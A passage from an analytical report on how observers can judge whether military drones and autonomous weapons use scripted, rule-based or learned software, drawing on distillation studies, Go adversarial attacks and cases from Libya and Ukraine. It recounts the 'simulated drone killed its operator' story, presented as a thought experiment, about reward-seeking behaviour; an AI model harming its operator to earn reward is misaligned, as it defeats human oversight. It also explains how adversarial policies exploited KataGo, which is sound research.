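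*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) measured how often decision trees chose the same actions as trained networks. The networks controlled teams of five to seven simulated drones, which searched a grid for targets and sent each other messages. Farooq and Iqbal fitted a tree to each drone's network and compared the two on cases not used in the fitting. The tree chose the same action 97.9 percent of the time. At 15 levels deep, a tree had about 1,800 decision points. The close match depended on giving the trees helpful inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target. With only the raw readings, agreement fell to 78.2 percent.

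With a 97.9 percent match, the tree and the network still choose different actions on about four steps in a run of 200. If the differences were independent, the two would agree on all 200 steps in only about 1.4 percent of runs (0.979²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.014). An observer with access to both programs could therefore soon tell that they were different, but not which was the network and which was the tree.

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) notes that a small tree can perform poorly when it imitates a complex policy. But according to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people can't work through a deep tree's calculations themselves, even though every step is a readable rule. These tasks are also all much simpler than air combat, so a tree that copied Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent might be enormous or inaccurate.

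An extracted tree has the form of a rule-based program, but it counts as learned under the definitions used here because training set its cutoffs. A company could train a network, extract a tree from it, install only the tree and truthfully say that its drone contains no neural network. *DiPRL* describes training that produces a program directly. Its program for the pole-balancing task, which a student could have written by hand, divides the possible situations into two regions and pushes left in one and right in the other.

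### Strange tactics and strange mistakes

Tactics that no pilot would use don't prove learning, though they are probably the most tempting sign of it. Heron's nose-to-nose attacks came from training, but a programmer could have written them. People can also pick up tactics from a trained program, as players of the board game Go have done.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a trained network with a search that looks ahead through possible moves. The attacking program, or adversary, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs can beat the adversary. The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large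 ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to detect is about to be captured.

Human experts learned this attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The tactic came from training, but a programmer could presumably turn it into rules. An air force could likewise find a maneuver through training in simulation and then write it into an ordinary state machine. A viewer might correctly guess that the maneuver came from machine learning and still be wrong to think that the aircraft runs learned software.

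KataGo's mistake is better evidence of learning than the adversary's tactic. KataGo plays far better than any human, yet it misses a danger that a novice can easily learn to spot. This makes sense for a network whose training games against itself rarely, if ever, included such rings. Engineers call a mismatch between training conditions and actual use *distribution shift*.

But Wang and colleagues were contrasting KataGo's blunders with human ones, and hand-written programs make inhuman mistakes too. If a programmer writes one rule for targets closer than 5 miles and another for targets farther than 5 miles, neither rule applies at exactly 5 miles, and the aircraft might fly straight past an easy target. Similarly, a drone that turns back whenever it rains might do so because its network wasn't trained on images with raindrops on the lens, because a rule sends it home in poor visibility,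 or because water got into a connector.

Finding a mistake like KataGo's is also difficult from the outside. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position as often as they liked. The attack also worked on other Go programs without that access, but someone had to discover it first. An observer of a foreign drone would mostly have to wait for it to make a mistake.

### What changes between versions

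A developer can edit a rule to remove one mistake completely without changing other behavior. Retraining tends to remove a mistake less completely and to change other behavior too. KataGo, a Go-playing program, has been changed in both ways.

An earlier adversary had beaten KataGo, when it played without search, by getting it to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a hand-written rule that kept KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The modified program was about as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search and 461 of 1,000 with search.

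Fixing the ring problem required retraining KataGo. Its developer started some of its practice games from positions with such rings, and the new versions defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then continued training the adversary against a retrained version. The adversary's win rate rose from 0 to 92 percent with only a slight variation of the old attack. Another adversary exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and won 91 percent of its games.

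Tseng and colleagues also tried a longer defense, in which KataGo and the adversary took turns improving for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries most of the time, but the last adversary still won 42 percent of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search per move. The researchers also tried a different type of network, and ring attacks beat it too.

After an update, an observer could therefore look for close variants of the old mistake. If the exact mistake is gone but slightly different versions remain, retraining is a reasonable guess, but a programmer who wrote a rule against one particular shape of ring would leave the same gaps. Developers can also retrain a network and edit the rules around it in the same update.

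Hardware can confuse the comparison further. Bastani and colleagues found that one of their decision trees, which played a simplified version of Pong, could miss the ball near the edge of the screen. They fixed this by adding a hand-written check at the top of the tree and, separately, by making the paddle slightly longer. Likewise, a drone that stops losing its target after an update may have new software or a better camera.

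### Exact repetition and small oscillations

A frozen network can fly a drone as repeatably as a script can, so seeing the same flight twice doesn't show that the drone is following a script. When Greco tested the finished agents, the software took the policy's preferred action instead of making the random choices it used in training, so the same start and inputs would produce essentially the same path every time.

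Repetition is more informative when the circumstances change. If a drone turns at 20 and 45 seconds in each of two fights, even though its opponent acted completely differently, it is most likely following a script. The flight paths may still differ, because wind and small differences at the start affect even a scripted aircraft.

Small oscillations in the controls may suggest a trained network, but how much a trained agent oscillates depends on its design. Greco found that trained agents oscillated or otherwise flew poorly more often as the simulation became more realistic and the tasks more varied. In a task that required reaching a random point in the sky, an agent that saw only the current moment succeeded in 28 percent of 100 tests, while two agents that also had information about recent moments each succeeded in 44 percent. Greco judged from the simulated flights that the agent with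 an internal memory was the smoothest. Some of the thesis's evidence of instability comes from scores that rose and fell during training, which someone watching the finished aircraft would not see.

A decision tree can oscillate much more than a neural network. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, trained a network to balance a pole on a cart and extracted a tree with at most seven levels from it. The tree kept the pole up in all 50 test runs, but it switched rapidly between pushing left and pushing right, while the network pushed smoothly. An observer who treated oscillation as a sign of a neural network would have misidentified both controllers. The tree could choose only from a fixed set of forces, so it kept pushing slightly too hard in one direction and then correcting. Any hand-written controller with only a few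 output levels can behave in the same way.

Other code may also change the commands before they reach the aircraft. Greco's simulator includes a hand-written filter that smooths an agent's commands:

new command = previous command + α · (requested command − previous command)

If the smoothing filter's α is 0.2 and an agent cuts the throttle from 100 to 70 percent, the aircraft receives 94, then 89.2, then 85.4 and so on. Separate hand-written code intervenes when the aircraft is close to a stall or banks too steeply. In a steep bank, this code rolls the aircraft back toward level and restricts how far the nose can move up or down. A viewer could see a smooth turn followed by a sharp recovery and credit both to the trained policy, even though the filter smoothed the turn and the hand-written code flew the recovery.

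With several aircraft, a viewer may watch one that has no learned behavior. In one experiment by Dantas and colleagues, two simulated F-16s fought two others beyond visual range. Only the leader of one pair used a learned policy, and only for engaging the enemy. Its wingman and both opponents followed rules that experts had written.

### Looking for a hand-written cutoff

An observer who can control the target can do better by changing one thing at a time. For example, the practice agents' rule from DeMay and colleagues is to head at full speed toward any target more than 10 miles away at an angle under 60 degrees. Suppose the agent cuts its throttle to 70 percent (an invented figure) when the angle is 60 degrees or more.

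The observer places a target 12 miles away at an angle of 50 degrees and records the throttle setting once it settles, then repeats this at each degree up to 70, for a total of 21 trials. The speeds, altitudes and distance have to be the same each time. Each trial also needs a fresh start, because a state machine's output might depend on the previous trial. The throttle stays at 100 percent through 59 degrees and drops to 70 percent at 60.

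That jump is decent evidence of a hand-written rule, mostly because 60 is a round number. Suppose that half of all programmers who put a cutoff somewhere between 50 and 70 degrees would choose 60, while training is equally likely to put one in any of the 20 one-degree gaps. A jump between 59 and 60 would then be ten times as likely under a written rule, since 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10. These numbers are invented, and the real ratio could be much lower for several reasons:

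- Extracted trees have sharp cutoffs, and so does a trained network that has to choose one action from a short list.
- People put round numbers into simulators. Guns in the AlphaDogfight contest did no damage beyond 3,000 feet, so a trained agent had a good reason to change its behavior near that distance.
- The jump may come from hand-written protection code around a trained policy.
- A number that is round in one unit may not be in another. Ten miles is about 16.1 kilometers, and 60 degrees is about 1.05 radians.

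A smooth response doesn't prove learning either. An engineer may not want the aircraft to switch back and forth when a target hovers around 60 degrees, and could replace the cutoff with a gradual change. With θ for the angle in degrees, one way to write it is

throttle = 100 − 30 / (1 + e^(−(θ − 60)/3))

| Angle (degrees) | Throttle with a cutoff (%) | Throttle with the formula (%) |
|---|---|---|
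| 50 | 100 | 99 |
| 55 | 100 | 95 |
| 59 | 100 | 87 |
| 60 | 70 | 85 |
| 61 | 70 | 83 |
| 65 | 70 | 75 |
| 70 | 70 | 71 |

The formula never changes the throttle by more than about 2.5 points from one degree to the next. A very small neural network, with a single element in its middle layer, computes exactly the same formula. If an engineer typed the numbers 100, 30, 60 and 3 into one aircraft and training arrived at them in another, the two would respond identically at every angle, so no sweep could distinguish them, however fine its steps.

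Many older guidance methods have no cutoff to find. Proportional navigation, for example, responds smoothly without any training. An aircraft's inertia also hides sudden changes in its commands from an observer who sees only its movement. A jet's speed can't change instantly even if its throttle command does.

The number of trials is a further problem. A sweep of one angle takes 21 trials, but the cutoff may appear only at certain distances, speeds or altitudes. Testing every combination of five quantities, with 21 values each, would take 21⁵ trials, or just over four million. That may be possible in a simulator, but someone outside the program could not run that many trials on a rival's fighter without the rival's cooperation.

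### How much one video is worth

Most observers can't run trials and have to make do with whatever the maker publishes. Bayes' rule shows how much a video should change their minds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this if the agent is learned ÷ chance of seeing this if it is rule-based)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a striking maneuver appears in 30 percent of a learned agent's fights and 10 percent of a rule-based agent's. An observer who thinks the two explanations are equally likely watches one randomly chosen fight and sees the maneuver. The odds become 3 to 1 in favor of learning, a probability of 75 percent. That is useful evidence but far from proof. If the observer had started with odds of 1 to 4 for learning, perhaps because the maker's earlier drones all used written rules, the new odds would be 3 to 4, or about 43 percent.

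Now suppose the maker records 20 fights and publishes the most impressive one. The video will show the maneuver if it happened in any of the 20:

- Learned agent: 1 − 0.7²⁰ ≈ 99.9 percent
- Rule-based agent: 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.14. An observer who began at 50 percent should move only to about 53 percent, so the video provides almost no information about how the agent was made. This can happen without any deception by the maker, since choosing the best clip is ordinary publicity.

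All 20 recordings together would be much more useful. If the maneuver appeared in 6 of them, the ratio would be

(0.3/0.1)⁶ × (0.7/0.9)¹⁴ ≈ 22

and the observer should be fairly confident that the agent was learned. If it appeared in only 2, the ratio would be about 0.1, which favors written rules by roughly 10 to 1. In both cases the maker could have published the same exciting clip.

These calculations assume the observer knows the 30 and 10 percent rates, but nobody outside the program is likely to know them for a real weapon. To estimate them, researchers would need many learned and many rule-based agents with similar skill at the same task. The rates could also change quickly, because a programmer who sees a good maneuver in a rival's video can add it to a rule-based agent.

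The same collection of agents could also be used to run a blind test of human viewers or a trained classifier. The studies of extracted trees measure how well a tree copies a network, but not whether anyone can tell the two apart by watching. A fair test would show judges pairs of fights, one by each kind of agent, and ask which agent was learned. Guessing would average 50 correct answers out of 100, so a score of 55 would be weak evidence that judges can tell the difference. The test should also use agents from developers whose work the judges have never seen. Otherwise a classifier could score well by recognizing one company's habits, such as how often its software issues commands, and fail on another company's drone.

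### Drone swarms on video

A drone light show and a reactive swarm can look the same on video. In the light show, each drone follows its own timed path, which a choreographer prepared on a computer, while each drone in a reactive swarm adjusts to its neighbors.

When 20 drones in a line turn one after another, the turn travels down the line like a wave. In a reactive swarm, each drone might begin its turn 0.2 seconds after its neighbor does, and the wave would reach the last drone after 19 × 0.2 = 3.8 seconds. A choreographer could produce the same wave by giving each drone a preset start time 0.2 seconds after its neighbor's. The choreographed drones' controllers would also correct for gusts of wind, and an observer could easily mistake those corrections for coordination.

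An accident would be more informative than the planned flying. If one drone crashes and its neighbors move to close the gap, timed paths are an unlikely explanation. But a computer on the ground could have detected the loss and sent all of them new waypoints, instead of the drones deciding for themselves. If the gap stays open, the swarm could still be reactive, because it may have a rule that each drone keeps its assigned place. Flying around an obstacle is weaker evidence, at least in a promotional video, because the maker knows where the obstacle is and can plan a path around it.

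Even a swarm that clearly reacts may not have learned to. A programmer can get convincing flock-like spacing from one short formula, which pushes each drone away from its neighbors:

push on drone i = Σ (pᵢ − pⱼ) / dᵢⱼ²

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the positions of drone i and a neighbor j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum covers all the neighbors. A neighbor 2 meters away pushes five times as hard as one 10 meters away. With a second term that pulls each drone toward the center of the group, the swarm can split around a tree and rejoin on the other side, even though the only rule about trees is to treat each one as another neighbor.

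Video also leaves out some of what the drones respond to. Farooq and Iqbal's simulated drones exchanged messages with any neighbor within eight grid squares, and both the networks and the trees used those messages to choose their actions. If a drone turned away from a target, a viewer wouldn't know whether it had failed to notice the target or had just received a message from another drone. A recording of the radio traffic might settle that, but the drone's response to the message could still be either written by a programmer or learned.

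## What can records and wreckage establish?

A script, a set of rules and a trained network can all produce the same video, so an outside observer needs evidence other than the weapon's behavior. That evidence can come from documents written by people who build, buy and test weapons, or from the parts of weapons that crashed or failed to explode. Both can be informative, but often about an easier question than whether the behavior was scripted, rule-based or learned.

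Suppose a drone dives on a truck. Learning was *possible* if the drone carried a computer that could run a trained model. It was *present* if such a model was installed. It was *responsible* for the dive only if the model's output, rather than an operator, a stored coordinate or a hand-written rule, turned the drone toward that truck. Journalists often cite evidence that learning was possible and conclude that it was responsible.

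| Evidence | Was learning possible? | Was it present? | Was it responsible for a particular act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing text | Weak support | Weak support | No |
| Officials' statements | Some support | Some support, if the official names the function | Rarely |
| Budget documents and contracts | Good support, if they mention training or data | Only that someone paid for it | No |
| Patents and technical papers | Yes | For the system in the paper; a patent doesn't show use | Sometimes, for the tests in the paper |
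| Test reports | Yes | Yes, for the version tested | Sometimes, for the test |
| Recovered hardware | Yes | No | No |
| Recovered software and model files | Yes | Yes | With logs, or a clear path in the code from model to steering |

The order is only rough. A circuit board is much harder to fake than a test report, but a good test report reveals more about the software.

### Brochures, contracts and papers

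Kronshtadt, a Russian maker of large drones, promoted a plan in 2021 for one aircraft to direct a swarm of up to ten smaller ones. Bondar reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) that there is no public evidence that anyone has fielded such a swarm, and that Ukrainian soldiers who spoke to CSIS could not confirm one. In 2023 Kronshtadt announced that it would develop swarm software with another manufacturer, which Bondar takes as a sign that its own efforts had failed. The announcement is probably better evidence of Kronshtadt's abilities than its promotional material, because a company has little reason to advertise a gap in what it can do.

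Officials' statements are stronger evidence when the official has worked with the system and describes one function, but they can still be badly wrong. In 2023 a US Air Force officer described a simulated drone that "killed its operator" because the operator kept it from earning points. The story spread as an account of a real simulation until the officer said it had been a thought experiment. It was believable partly because badly designed rewards do produce behavior that nobody wanted, but that was not evidence that the simulation had taken place.

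Contracts show what a government paid for. An order for thousands of labeled pictures of tanks would be good evidence that some function is supposed to be learned. So would an order for Mushtra-E, a Kronshtadt product that retrains image recognition networks on a unit's own footage and sends the new versions back to its drones. Neither order would show which drones ended up with a trained network. Most contracts that reach the public are vaguer. The Air Force's agreements for loyal wingman software, for example, reward combat capability and don't mention machine learning.

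A patent covers a method whether or not its owner ever uses it. Technical papers are more reliable but apply only to the system they describe, and it is tempting to apply them to other systems. An operator of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition made by ZALA Aero, said in an interview that he can switch on a feature called "Ira" for the final approach, and that it "takes over and does the job". Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that uses trained networks on ZALA's civilian drones to find fires and faults in energy infrastructure, and suggests that the military drones use the same software architecture. The suggestion is reasonable, but IRRA, as Bondar describes it, marks objects in a video and reports their location, while Ira reportedly steers, so at least part of the military software must be different.

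Test reports come closest to settling whether a behavior was scripted, rule-based or learned, especially when they name the function, the software version and the conditions. Even complete records may not show why a system took a particular action. Lockheed Martin's engineers had the code, training history and recordings of their dogfighting agent, but they still only suspected why it broke off its attacks at close range.

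### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known report of a "killer robot" in combat is two sentences long. In March 2021 a UN panel that monitors the arms embargo on Libya described how forces of the Government of National Accord, with Turkish help, had driven back those of Khalifa Haftar a year earlier. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops (United Nations, 2021). It named the Kargu-2 as an example of such a weapon and also mentioned other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link to their operator, and called this "fire, forget and find".

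The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. The panel's use of "or" means that remotely piloted aircraft could have made all of the attacks. "Programmed to attack" describes how someone had set up the weapons, not what a particular one did. The passage doesn't identify any single strike, and it doesn't mention training or neural networks.

Analysts disagreed first about whether anyone had died. The panel's next paragraph contains the phrase "significant casualties", and The Verge, in an article that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints in its casebook, took this to mean casualties among Haftar's forces. In the panel's text, the phrase directly follows a mention of Pantsir S-1 air defense systems, and the rest of the sentence is about operating them in a passive mode to avoid jamming, so the casualties were most likely Pantsirs.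 The Verge still noted that the panel had not said outright that autonomous weapons killed people. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) made the same point and referred to a "possible use" of such weapons, whereas UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* treated the passage as describing an actual strike on a retreating column.

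The report offers little evidence to settle this. A footnote to the section lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, outside analysis, the panel's own work and social media commentary, without linking any of them to the Kargu-2. A table records the drone as a transfer from Turkey, identified on May 27, 2020, and cites a one-page infographic as support. That was enough for the panel to show that Turkey had broken the embargo, which required identifying the weapon and its supplier but not its software.

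The same table includes an Israeli Harpy, a radar-hunting drone that could find its targets with a simple list of frequencies. So even if a weapon in Libya did "fire, forget and find", it need not have used machine learning.

The evidence that the Kargu-2 uses machine learning comes mostly from advertising by its manufacturer, STM. KPBS (2021) wrote only that the drone "purports to use" machine learning and real-time image processing. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacks on its own and said that an operator has to press a button, according to The EurAsian Times. Another Turkish official's denial, quoted in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, concerned the Turkish armed forces' procedure for issuing the final order, but the drone may be capable of more than that procedure allows. The headline of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*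 is about what the Kargu-2 can do, but the article's first sentence is about whether anyone had used it to strike autonomously in Libya.

The advertising and the denials can all be true. In a product description in Yüzde 100 Yerli, the drone navigates by itself and attacks targets that an operator has detected. In that case, a trained network might follow a vehicle on the camera image after a person has chosen it. The Kargu-2 plausibly carried learned image processing in 2020, but there is no good public evidence that such software chose a target in Libya. A recovered drone with readable memory could provide that evidence.

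### What a processor can and can't show

The evidence is better for Russian drones in Ukraine, because many of them come down in pieces large enough to examine. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, June 2025) reports that Ukraine's defense intelligence agency found that the V2U's main computer was a Chinese Leetop A203, built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module that does many calculations at once. Bondar gives the board as a Leetop A603, which may reflect a different batch or a mistake, but both accounts agree on the Nvidia module. Tom's Hardware, citing a Ukrainian military official, also describes a Jetson Orin in the MS001, a newer version of the Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone.

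A Jetson can certainly run a neural network that recognizes vehicles. Calibre Defence notes that many companies use these modules for AI-enabled defense systems, including Helsing, whose software flew the Gripen. But the V2U has another use for one. According to UNITED24 Media, it finds its way by comparing live camera images with terrain photographs that its crew loaded before launch. A program can do this without any training, by sliding a stored picture T across the camera image I and computing, for each shift (u, v),

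S(u,v) = Σ ( I(x+u, y+v) − T(x,y) )²

where the sum covers every pixel (x, y) of the stored picture. The shift with the smallest S is the best match and shows how far the drone is from where it should be. If the stored picture is 64 pixels square and the program tries 100 shifts in each direction, every camera image takes about 41 million squared differences. At 30 images a second that is 1.2 billion, which is a good reason to buy a fast processor. (Trained networks can match terrain too, so the photographs don't rule out learning either.)

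Finding a Jetson computer in a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made largely of foam and plywood, is strong evidence that the drone was meant to perform some demanding computing task, but it doesn't show which one. The earliest Molniya reportedly cost about $300, and a Jetson also costs a few hundred dollars. A manufacturer is unlikely to double the price of a disposable drone for a part it doesn't need.

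Finding no advanced processor in wreckage is more informative than finding one, but only about large networks. Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions, Kronshtadt's main product, found no advanced onboard computer of the kind AI usually needs. This is evidence against a large network doing image recognition on the aircraft, but it doesn't disprove Kronshtadt's claims about AI in the operator's ground workstation.

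Finding only a weak computer wouldn't rule out a small learned policy either. Lockheed Martin's flight-control network has 12,288 elements in its middle layer and four outputs. With 30 inputs (an invented number), it would need about 418,000 multiplications per command, or 21 million a second, which a computer much weaker than a Jetson can manage. *Ukranian Drones*, an unofficial repost of a press feature, reports that some Ukrainian drones use Raspberry Pis, which are cheap hobby computers, to run software trained on large data sets.

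Counting parts across many drones has the same limitation. Bondar's count of 705 "AI-relevant" components from Russian uncrewed systems includes memory chips and sensors. It shows which parts Russia can get, and that American firms supplied 57 percent of the processors, but not how many of the drones ran a trained model.

Communications hardware can also show whether a person could have steered a drone. V2U drones that came down in June and July 2025 had LTE modems, which connect to mobile phone networks, and UNITED24 Media reports that operators could use the link to fly the drone manually. Drones from October and November had no modem or other external link. A person could hardly have steered those drones, so either the software picked the target or someone had stored the target's location before launch.

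The modems also weaken a striking story about the V2U. In May 2025, a group of seven reportedly left its planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. Bondar sees this as the group's own decision. But drones recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the group, and someone watching from the ground could not have told the difference.

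Bondar also writes that the V2U "reportedly" runs YOLOv5, a widely used neural network for finding objects in images. If so, the drone has a learned function. Bondar adds that the network recognizes objects by contrast, shape and motion rather than by semantic classification, but YOLOv5 normally gives each object a class label such as "truck". Either the drone uses the network in an unusual way or the description mixes two programs. An examiner with a copy of the model file could quickly determine which.

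### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

Ukrainian investigators say they did get inside the software of a Russian drone that killed three civilians on July 6, 2026. Kramer, in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), reported their findings for The New York Times. The drone was a Molniya. Its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station in Zaporizhzhia, and the investigators believe that it was meant to choose its exact target there, probably propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) goes through the evidence item by item, and the items differ in strength:

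| Finding | Who has vouched for it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Ukrainian officials and experts | No operator steered the drone |
| Jetson Orin module | Reporters photographed modules in two other drones, and Nvidia identified them | Learning was possible |
| Terrain images in the module's memory | Ukrainian officials | The module helped with navigation, by a trained model or by simple matching |
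| Code showing which targets the drone had been trained to recognize | Ukrainian officials | Learning was present |

Bondar told the newspaper that the Nvidia module was the best proof of Russian experiments with autonomous AI. Outsiders have checked it more thoroughly than any other part of the evidence. The code would be far better proof if it matches the officials' description, because a developer has to deliberately add propane tanks to the objects a model recognizes. The standard public version of YOLOv5, for instance, recognizes 80 everyday categories that don't include propane tanks, so it would need extra training on pictures of them.

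Kramer quotes a Ukrainian drone expert who called the weapon "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". This fairly describes a hybrid system, with a scripted destination, navigation by landmarks, and a learned recognizer for the last stretch. The headline's phrase "guided entirely by AI" is less accurate, because a person picked the gas station as the destination.

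It is less clear that the learned part caused the deaths. The drone hit a wall on its way to the gas station and exploded before reaching the tanks. The recognizer may have detected a tank and steered the drone toward it, with no adjustment for the wall, or the drone may have drifted off course before the recognizer detected anything. In the second case, a purely scripted drone could have killed the same people.

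Investigators could do more with the material they say they have. They could run the recovered model on pictures of the gas station, taken along the drone's likely approach, and see whether it detects the tanks. They could also trace the code from the model's output to the steering commands, since a list of target types proves little if the rest of the program doesn't use it. A log with times and confidence scores would be the best evidence, if the drone kept one and it survived. Publishing the model file would let people outside Ukraine's government repeat the first two steps.

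### When a person picks the target

Self-targeting drones are still the exception. Meduza reports that until now Ukraine and Russia have used machine vision on a large scale only in the final stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, found that both countries' systems remain mainly operator-driven, despite claims of full autonomy. Ukrainian and Russian developers call the final stage the "last mile". They automate it mainly because jamming tends to cut the video link just as the drone gets close to its target.

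The pilot flies by video until the target is in view, then marks it on the screen. The software then keeps the marked object in the center of the image and steers toward it, even if the link fails. It can find the object in each new image using the same matching formula as for terrain, where T is now a small picture of the target. As the drone closes from 500 meters to 50, the target appears ten times as wide, so the software has to keep updating T. None of this requires training. A network trained on vehicles may do better when a truck passes behind a tree, because it can recognize the truck when it reappears.

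Some trackers adjust a small filter to the target during the approach. This is online learning in a narrow sense, and what the drone learns is lost a few seconds later.

"AI terminal guidance" can refer to any of these methods. In April 2026, Bondar wrote that the Molniya homed in on a moving object that stood out from its background, without classifying it, and reported that all mass-produced versions had some such function. Three months later, the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia reportedly carried a network trained on specific targets. Two Molniyas may therefore have had very different software even though both could fairly be called AI-guided, and a photograph of the airframe won't show which software a drone carried.

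Public sources establish that some onboard software in Ukrainian drones is trained, but they seldom establish which functions of which drone model are. Where an operator has marked the target, a learned tracker follows that target and does not choose what to attack. If the drone hits the wrong vehicle, the cause could be the tracker losing the right one or the operator marking the wrong one.

Ukraine may also have tested drones that choose their own targets. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist, describes a one-off test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and killed two Russian soldiers. The claim comes from a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (August 2026) still treated it as unconfirmed. Even if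 it is true, destroying everything requires less recognition than destroying only tanks, and a hand-written program that dives on anything that moves could do it.

### Who gains from a wrong description

Manufacturers usually have reason to exaggerate autonomy, but STM has also had reason to play it down. In 2021, when critics were accusing it of selling killer robots, Güleryüz stressed the operator's button. Five years later, STM (2026) quoted him praising the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by a swarm of 20 Kargus at a Turkish military exercise, which he called a world first. The product may have changed a great deal by then. But according to Defence Industry Europe's *STM conducts Türkiye’s first live-ammunition swarm UAV test*, one operator controlled the swarm in an earlier 2026 test, and it split up among three assigned targets and attacked "on a single command". If the exercise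 worked in the same way, a person still gave the order to attack.

The people a weapon is used against can also exaggerate what it does. Ukraine benefits when foreign governments worry about self-targeting Russian drones with American chips, because that helps its case for tighter export controls. Some of its findings have held up to outside checks, but this motive is a reason to give more weight to what Nvidia confirmed than to what officials described. Nvidia also has an interest in calling the Jetson a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups.

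The incentive to understate a system's use of AI is harder to see, because understatements seldom make news. The Pentagon's directive sets extra requirements for AI without defining it, so a contractor could reduce its paperwork by describing a trained function as automation. It might tell investors and generals about a neural network but call it an "image processing module" in documents for reviewing officials. None of the public evidence here shows that a contractor has done this.

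Such interests don't always bias claims in a predictable direction, so discounting every claim of AI by a fixed amount isn't enough. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. If STM had admitted in 2021 that a Kargu-2 had picked its own target in Libya, that would have been much stronger evidence than its boast in 2026.

### How to read a new claim

Four steps are usually enough to find out how much a claim supports. STM's 2026 announcement works as an example.

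1. **Name the function.** "Fully autonomous destruction of targets" could cover flying to the area, dividing the drones among the targets, choosing the targets, or the final dive. Each needs its own answer.
2. **Ask what made that function's behavior.** Stored waypoints could have taken the drones to the area. A short formula could have assigned each one to the nearest target. The final dive could have used simple image matching or a trained network. Only choosing among unfamiliar objects would strongly suggest training, and the announcement doesn't establish that the drones did this.
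3. **Grade the source.** This is a manufacturer's press release about its own product. It is decent evidence that the swarm hit its targets, because the attack took place at a major military exercise. It is weak evidence about the software. Learning was possible, and STM's older advertising suggests that it was present, but nothing shows that it was responsible for the hits.
4. **State what would change the judgment.** A test report explaining who or what selected the targets would help, as would a technical paper on the recognition software. A Kargu recovered with its model file and flight log could settle the question for that drone, at least until STM's next software update.

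## Why does the difference matter for judging risk?

Public evidence seldom settles whether a weapon's behavior is scripted, rule-based or learned, but the difference matters for judging risk. All three kinds of system can kill the wrong people, though they tend to do so in different circumstances, and engineers have different ways of finding the fault in each beforehand.

### When the plan or the rule is wrong

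A script fails when conditions no longer match the plan. Suppose a crew stores the coordinates of a parked tank column and a missile arrives 20 minutes later. If the tanks left at once at 20 kilometers an hour, they could be almost 7 kilometers away, and the missile will hit an empty field or whoever has stopped there since. Planners can foresee this without studying the software if they know how old the information is and how fast the target moves.

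Rules can fail because a condition is wrong or because two sensible conditions interact. A drone might have one rule that makes it climb when it loses its radio link and another that makes it descend when it is above 400 feet. If it loses the link behind a tall hill, it may bob up and down around 400 feet until the battery runs out, even though each rule would pass a test by itself. A program with 20 true-or-false conditions has 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, and its designers will have thought about very few of them.

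Hand-written code can also contain arithmetic errors. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Register (2004) quotes the US government audit, which blamed a software problem in the control computer of the Patriot air defense battery that should have stopped the missile. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, and one tenth has no exact binary form, so each tick introduced an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After an hour the total was only 0.003 seconds, so a short test would have found almost nothing wrong. After 100 hours of continuous running it was 0.34 seconds, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometer.

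### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Twelve years later, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own.

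The computer recognized such missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply from identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that answers coded queries. In outline, and leaving out details that the summary doesn't give, the rule was:

if the track flies like an anti-radiation missile, and no IFF reply arrives, classify it as one

Programmers had based the first condition on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so it was very broad. The Tornado met it when it began descending toward its base. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

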